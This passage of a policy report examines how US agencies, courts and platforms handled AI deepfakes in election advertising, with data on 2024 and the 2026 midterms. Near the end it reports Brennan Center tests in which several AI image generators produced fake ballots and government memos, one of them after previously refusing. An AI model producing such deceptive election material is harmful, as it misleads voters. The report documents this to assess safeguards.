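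Suppose candidate A's campaign makes a video in which a cloned candidate B promises to abolish Social Security, something B never promised. The two readings would apply roughly as follows.

| How the video appears | Public Citizen's reading | Cooksey's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A's campaign runs it under its own name, with no mention of AI | Covered | Not covered, because the ad names its real source |
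| A's campaign runs it under the name of B's campaign | Covered | Covered |
| A's campaign leaks it anonymously as a secret recording | Covered | Probably not covered, unless it seems to come from B's campaign |
| A's campaign runs it under its own name, with a prominent notice that AI made it and the speech is fictitious | Not covered | Not covered |
| An independent group runs it without asking for donations | Not covered | Not covered |

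The readings differ only in the first and third rows. The third is close to what Public Citizen feared most, a fake that goes viral too late for anyone to expose it. The readings agree on the last row, and Public Citizen conceded that no rule under this law could cover outside groups.

Cooksey had the stronger argument about the text. To violate the provision, candidates must misrepresent *themselves* as acting for another candidate or party, and an ad marked "Paid for by A" does not do that. The 52 members of Congress who commented in October 2023 left out this requirement when they wrote that a deceptive AI ad would amount to a candidate misrepresenting "themselves to voters". Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), two advocacy groups, also told the FEC that it already had the authority to act. But Lindenbaum had doubted this from the start, so the split was not simply between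 the parties.

Cooksey's supporting arguments were weaker. He cited the bills before Congress, including the Senate version of Clarke's, as further evidence that the FEC lacked authority. Clarke had written her bill to give the FEC a new job, but he used it to argue against the FEC doing anything in the meantime. The bill would have required labels on honest AI ads as well as deceptive ones, so it is weak evidence of how far an existing fraud law extends.

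He also said the agency had no expertise in AI. That objection fits poorly with the interpretive rule he signed, under which the technology used makes no difference. He argued that doctored pictures were nothing new in politics, citing a composite photograph circulated by Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff in 1950 that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking to a former Communist leader. People quickly recognized it as a fake, but Tydings lost his seat that year, so the example offers little reassurance.

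Weintraub accepted that the law was limited but thought the FEC could have done more within it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, she said a faster agency could have issued a rule before the November election. The rule could have explained how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes, and whether a deepfake has to be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. Those answers would have helped campaigns even under Cooksey's reading, and the FEC could have given them without understanding voice cloning.

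The other two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, helped write the interpretive rule instead. In their *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), they called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would pass something broader. They doubted that rogue actors would obey a disclaimer requirement the way a candidate's campaign would. Public Citizen's co-president Lisa Gilbert called the FEC's decision "spineless and shameful" (Common Dreams, *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*).

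### Satire and compelled speech

Even an agency with clear authority would have had to distinguish deceptive fakes from jokes. Cooksey said the FEC was not ready to make that distinction. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, argued that officials would need too much context to decide whether a fake was meant to do damage, and that the difficulty of telling misrepresentation from parody could discourage protected speech. Its example was the DeSantis campaign's fake picture of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, which harms Trump only among people who dislike Fauci.

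Public Citizen responded that parody is not fraud because it is not meant to deceive. This works as a definition but is less help to a campaign that has to guess in advance whether an official will see its ad as parody. Even after Chris Kohls's fake Harris ad was released, observers disagreed about whether it would fool most people.

A disclosure rule avoids some of this problem, since a labeled joke can still run. But it makes people say something they might not want to, and Cooksey called the FCC's proposal "a form of compelled speech". FIRE (2024), a free-speech group, accused the FCC of preparing for a "regulatory land rush".

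The usual defense of AI disclaimers is that the Supreme Court has accepted disclaimers on political ads. In *McConnell* and *Citizens United* it applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the disclaimer and a sufficiently important government interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* explains. Cooksey himself quoted *Citizens United* on disclosure as a less restrictive alternative when he argued against a ban on deceptive ads. But those cases concerned notices about who was behind an ad. A notice about how an ad was made is harder to justify if it is also required for harmless uses of AI, as it would have been under both the FCC's proposal and Clarke's bill.

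Kohls sued California over a September 2024 law that banned materially deceptive election content close to a vote and allowed parody only with a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, on 2 October 2024, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, which would have filled Kohls's screen and obscured the joke. Mendez left in place a requirement for spoken notices in audio-only material, so he objected partly to the label's size, not to all disclosure.

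In August 2025 he struck down the ban for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230's protections for platforms. The second ruling is relevant to the law Clarke wants, which would make platforms label all manipulated content. Congress, unlike a state, could change Section 230 to allow such a law. One trial judge's decisions do not bind other courts, however, and in January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota declined to block that state's deepfake law in another suit by Kohls, without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment.

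### The agencies after 2024

Carr, who had voted against the disclosure proposal, became chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Under him, the FCC has still acted on political broadcasting. In January 2026 it issued guidance on the rule that stations must offer rival candidates equal airtime, and Carr said the industry had misinterpreted earlier decisions, according to NewscastStudio's *Broadcast sector faces renewed scrutiny on political airtime, foreign investment* (2026). Congress wrote the equal-time requirement into law, so he can enforce it and still argue that the FCC was never authorized to require AI labels.

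The FEC needs four votes to make a rule. Cooksey resigned in early 2025, President Trump dismissed Weintraub soon afterwards, and Dickerson left at the end of April. The three remaining commissioners could not have reopened the petition even if they had all wanted to.

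## How disclosure rules performed in 2024 and 2026

Clarke and Klobuchar predicted a "dangerous deluge" of AI fakes during the 2024 campaign. No count showed one that year, though every count had large gaps. In 2026, campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads, and most of the ads researchers found carried no AI disclosure.

### How much deceptive AI content appeared in 2024

Around 2024's major elections, from Bangladesh to the United States, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms. This is Meta's own figure, which Clegg (2024) published a month after the US vote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*.

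The percentage is of limited use because Clegg gave no number of posts or views, gave no separate figure for the United States, and did not distinguish paid ads from ordinary posts. As he worded it, the figure compared political AI content with misinformation on any subject, which makes the share smaller. A fake also counted only if a fact-checker selected it and recognized it as AI. Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024), in *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, noted that Meta exempted politicians from fact-checking, so a deepfake posted by a candidate would probably not have counted.

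Some fakes may also make no claim that a fact-checker could rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Facebook's AI Failure* (2024) found AI-generated images on Facebook of invented Americans, including veterans and police officers, who appeared to make political endorsements. The images were in ordinary posts, which drew millions of likes, comments and shares. Many commenters seemed to find the images credible, although others warned that they were fake. The researchers checked the images with detection software and asked other researchers to verify the results, according to Axios' *AI-generated political memes rack up Facebook likes* (2024). They could not find a clear way to report AI-generated content to Facebook. Clarke had asked Meta a similar question about ads a year earlier.

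Meta's figure also provides little information about X. Clegg wrote that fictitious videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at individual cases instead. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases.

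Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit, in which "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. Cheap fakes are misleading media made without AI, such as slowed-down footage. The hit-and-run video about Kamala Harris in Clarke's September 2024 letter was a cheap fake made with stage actors. A rule limited to AI would not have covered that video or, if the seven-to-one ratio is right, most of the other fakes.

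They acknowledge that their database has limits. Seventy-eight cases is a very small number for a year in which as many as two billion people could vote, and many may be missing. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133, though it began in September 2023. Journalists are also more likely to hear of a fake presidential robocall than of a forged clip in a county race. The database counts each case once, however many people saw it.

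The cost comparison partly supports critics such as Cohn. The fake Biden call took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact. A human impressionist would have been affordable too, but the price difference matters more for a thousand recordings than for one, and Clarke and Klobuchar were worried about volume. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI does not make it cheaper to reach an audience, and that people mostly accept falsehoods that suit what they already believe. The experience of 2024 fits their argument better than the forecast of a flood of fakes.

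Writing for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in February 2024, Barrett and his co-authors had ranked the risks in the same order. They put the distribution of false content on social media ahead of its creation with AI, partly because the companies had cut their election staff. Meta's elections team had shrunk from more than 300 people to 60 by November 2022. The rumor about Haitian immigrants in Springfield later supported their forecast. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven that story, or the falsehoods about federal hurricane relief that spread in the same weeks.

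The ranking is not an argument against labels, since Barrett and colleagues wanted AI companies to label all AI content, which is close to what Clarke was asking for by September 2024. They also reported research by Hany Farid in which AI-made faces were often indistinguishable from real ones, which supports her premise that voters cannot rely on sight to spot fakes. Yet nearly nine in ten of the 1,104 likely voters in the center's survey felt at least somewhat confident that they could spot false news.

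### Why 2024 hardly tested the ad rules

To know whether advertisers obeyed Meta's and Google's disclosure rules, researchers would need to know how many ads should have carried a disclosure and how many did. They struggled to count even the ads that did. A team writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, searched both companies' public ad archives for AI labels, but the data that researchers could export didn't include them. The team had to go through the political ads by hand, looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created".

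The archive doesn't show whether an ad without that line needed no label or was a deepfake whose maker ignored the rule.

Evidence on other ad rules suggests that enforcement was patchy. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, found that X, Meta and Google had all allowed ads with false claims about the integrity of the election. In an earlier test described by Barrett and colleagues, investigators submitted 20 ads with false voting information to each of several platforms before the 2022 midterms. TikTok approved 18 of them, although it banned political ads. Facebook approved seven, and YouTube rejected them all. Neither study was about AI, but a wrong voting date is easier to check than a cloned voice, so a company that misses wrong dates will probably miss some cloned voices too.

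There may have been few violations to find. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. The group may have searched less thoroughly then. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026) described tracking AI ads as a new line of analysis. But less thorough tracking probably explains at most a small part of what happened next.

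### The 2026 midterms

By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI ads, with about $20 million spent on them. The table compares its two later counts. The September figures come from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the October figures, which run to the 11th, in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, as did Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

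| | Early September 2026 | 11 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ads identified | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | Just under $80 million | More than $137 million |
| Ads with an AI disclaimer | 31% | 27% |
| Republican share of ads | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | 83% | 88% |

These are paid ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital platforms. The researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and looked for synthetic images in the campaign ads they tracked. Their staff then confirmed the suspected cases. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm, which put all political ad spending in the cycle at more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). The AI ads that Wesleyan found accounted for a little over 1% of that total.

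The true number of AI ads is almost certainly higher, as the researchers stress. A search for disclaimers will find most of the ads that have one, but an ad with convincing synthetic footage and no disclaimer is easy to miss, so the share of all AI ads that carried a disclaimer was probably below 27%.

In September, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, or roughly $550,000 per undisclosed ad and $350,000 per disclosed one. Disclosure did not improve as the election approached. If Wesleyan did not reclassify any earlier ads, only about nine of the 56 ads it added between the two counts carried a disclaimer.

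According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), most state laws on AI in election material apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote, so nearly all of them were in force by early October. But nearly all the labeling laws that states passed up to 2025 covered only "materially deceptive" uses of AI.

An AI-generated ad without a disclaimer does not always break a rule. Wesleyan counted any ad that AI had generated or enhanced, which can include an ad that uses a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a series of ads from the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. The ads did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law did not require them to.

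The totals also don't show how well Meta's and Google's rules worked, because they combine online ads with television ads, which those rules don't cover. The FCC's abandoned proposal would have covered the broadcast ads.

Some of the ads without disclaimers used AI for more than harmless stock footage. Nearly half of the 220 ads showed AI-generated versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which drew on reporting by The New York Times. About 59 ads had a disclaimer. Even if all of those showed a synthetic politician, some 40 other ads did so without one. In one undisclosed ad, a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. That ad had more than $200,000 of television time.

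State disclosure laws did make AI ads easier to identify. Researchers could identify many of them only because the ads ran in one of the roughly 30 states that require some form of notice. Erika Franklin Fowler, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, said that without a disclaimer it would be hard to know that some of the ads used AI. Ordinary viewers, who have less experience analyzing political ads, presumably need the label too.

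### What a notice tells viewers

Front Line Action, a Republican-aligned group, ran an ad attacking Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. In an invented scene, he plays a board game whose cards include "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad carried written and spoken notices that it was created wholly or partly with AI, as Clarke's bill would have required. The group defended it as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements". A viewer who noticed the disclaimer would have learned that the pictures were synthetic, but not whether El-Sayed held the views on the cards.

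Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writes in a Bible and declares that God is nonbinary. Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal reported that it put Talarico's real statements in an unbelievable setting. After 20 seconds, a line at the bottom of the screen said that AI had generated "certain video content". The line did not specify which parts were real, and viewers who stopped watching before it appeared did not see any disclosure.

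Other campaigns made the disclosure part of the attack. In Pennsylvania, the Republican Stacy Garrity ran an ad in which a synthetic Governor Josh Shapiro said that it was made with AI "thanks to big, beautiful data centers" before talking about political contributions. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, introduced one ad by saying that his campaign had asked AI what a truthful ad for Governor Kathy Hochul would look like. Both ads disclosed the use of AI more openly than Meta's label does, and the disclosure does not seem to have weakened the joke.

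Political consultants fear the opposite effect. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants said that disclaimers can make honest ads look untrustworthy. Her members have an interest in fewer labels, but her worry is plausible. In a survey by the association's foundation, 84% of likely voters disapproved of campaigns using AI to imitate even their own candidate's voice. A campaign might therefore lose support by disclosing that it had done this, even with the candidate's consent. Talarico ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI," evidently thinking that avoiding AI would appeal to voters.

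The same survey found that 95% objected to an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. But Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still be influenced by its misinformation. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity in 2024. A label is a weak remedy for that, because deepfakes can have this effect even on viewers who know the footage is fake.

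Measuring the effect of a label requires an experiment, which neither the survey nor these examples provide. Researchers would show viewers the same ad, with a notice for a randomly chosen group, then ask them what they believe and how much they trust each candidate. If Sweet is right, the people who saw the notice would trust the sponsor less even when the ad was accurate. For Clarke's case to hold, they would also have to be less likely to believe the false parts of a deceptive ad.

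### Ordinary posts and image tools in 2026

Campaigns also share AI videos as ordinary posts. Blakeman posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October and disclosed the use of AI in only a few. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video of a fellow Republican, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", without disclosing the use of AI. Yet YouTube labeled a video from a parody channel that depicts politicians as small children, though hardly anyone could have mistaken it for real.

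Meta's 2024 figure has no US equivalent for 2026, because the company announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program and rely on notes from users instead. The nearest substitute comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and covers falsehoods of every kind. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October. X accounted for 57% of those appearances, and 17 of the claims had started there. NewsGuard did not establish how many involved AI, so its count is better evidence of where falsehoods spread than of how people made them.

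In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked six AI image generators for fake election material. All six produced some, including realistic images of ballots and a purported government memo. When it repeated the test in October, one company's safeguards had improved significantly, two companies' tools had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the other three had changed little. That month, Meta's tool produced a fake draft of an executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to do in April.

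Clegg also reported that Meta had rejected 590,000 requests to generate images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the 2024 vote. The figure shows that Meta's filter was active, but it doesn't measure how many requests got past the filter or how many users then turned to another company's tool.

In the October test, Google's Gemini produced more realistic images than before. They had only an invisible watermark that software can detect, so a voter would learn that an image was synthetic only if a platform checked for the watermark and added a label.
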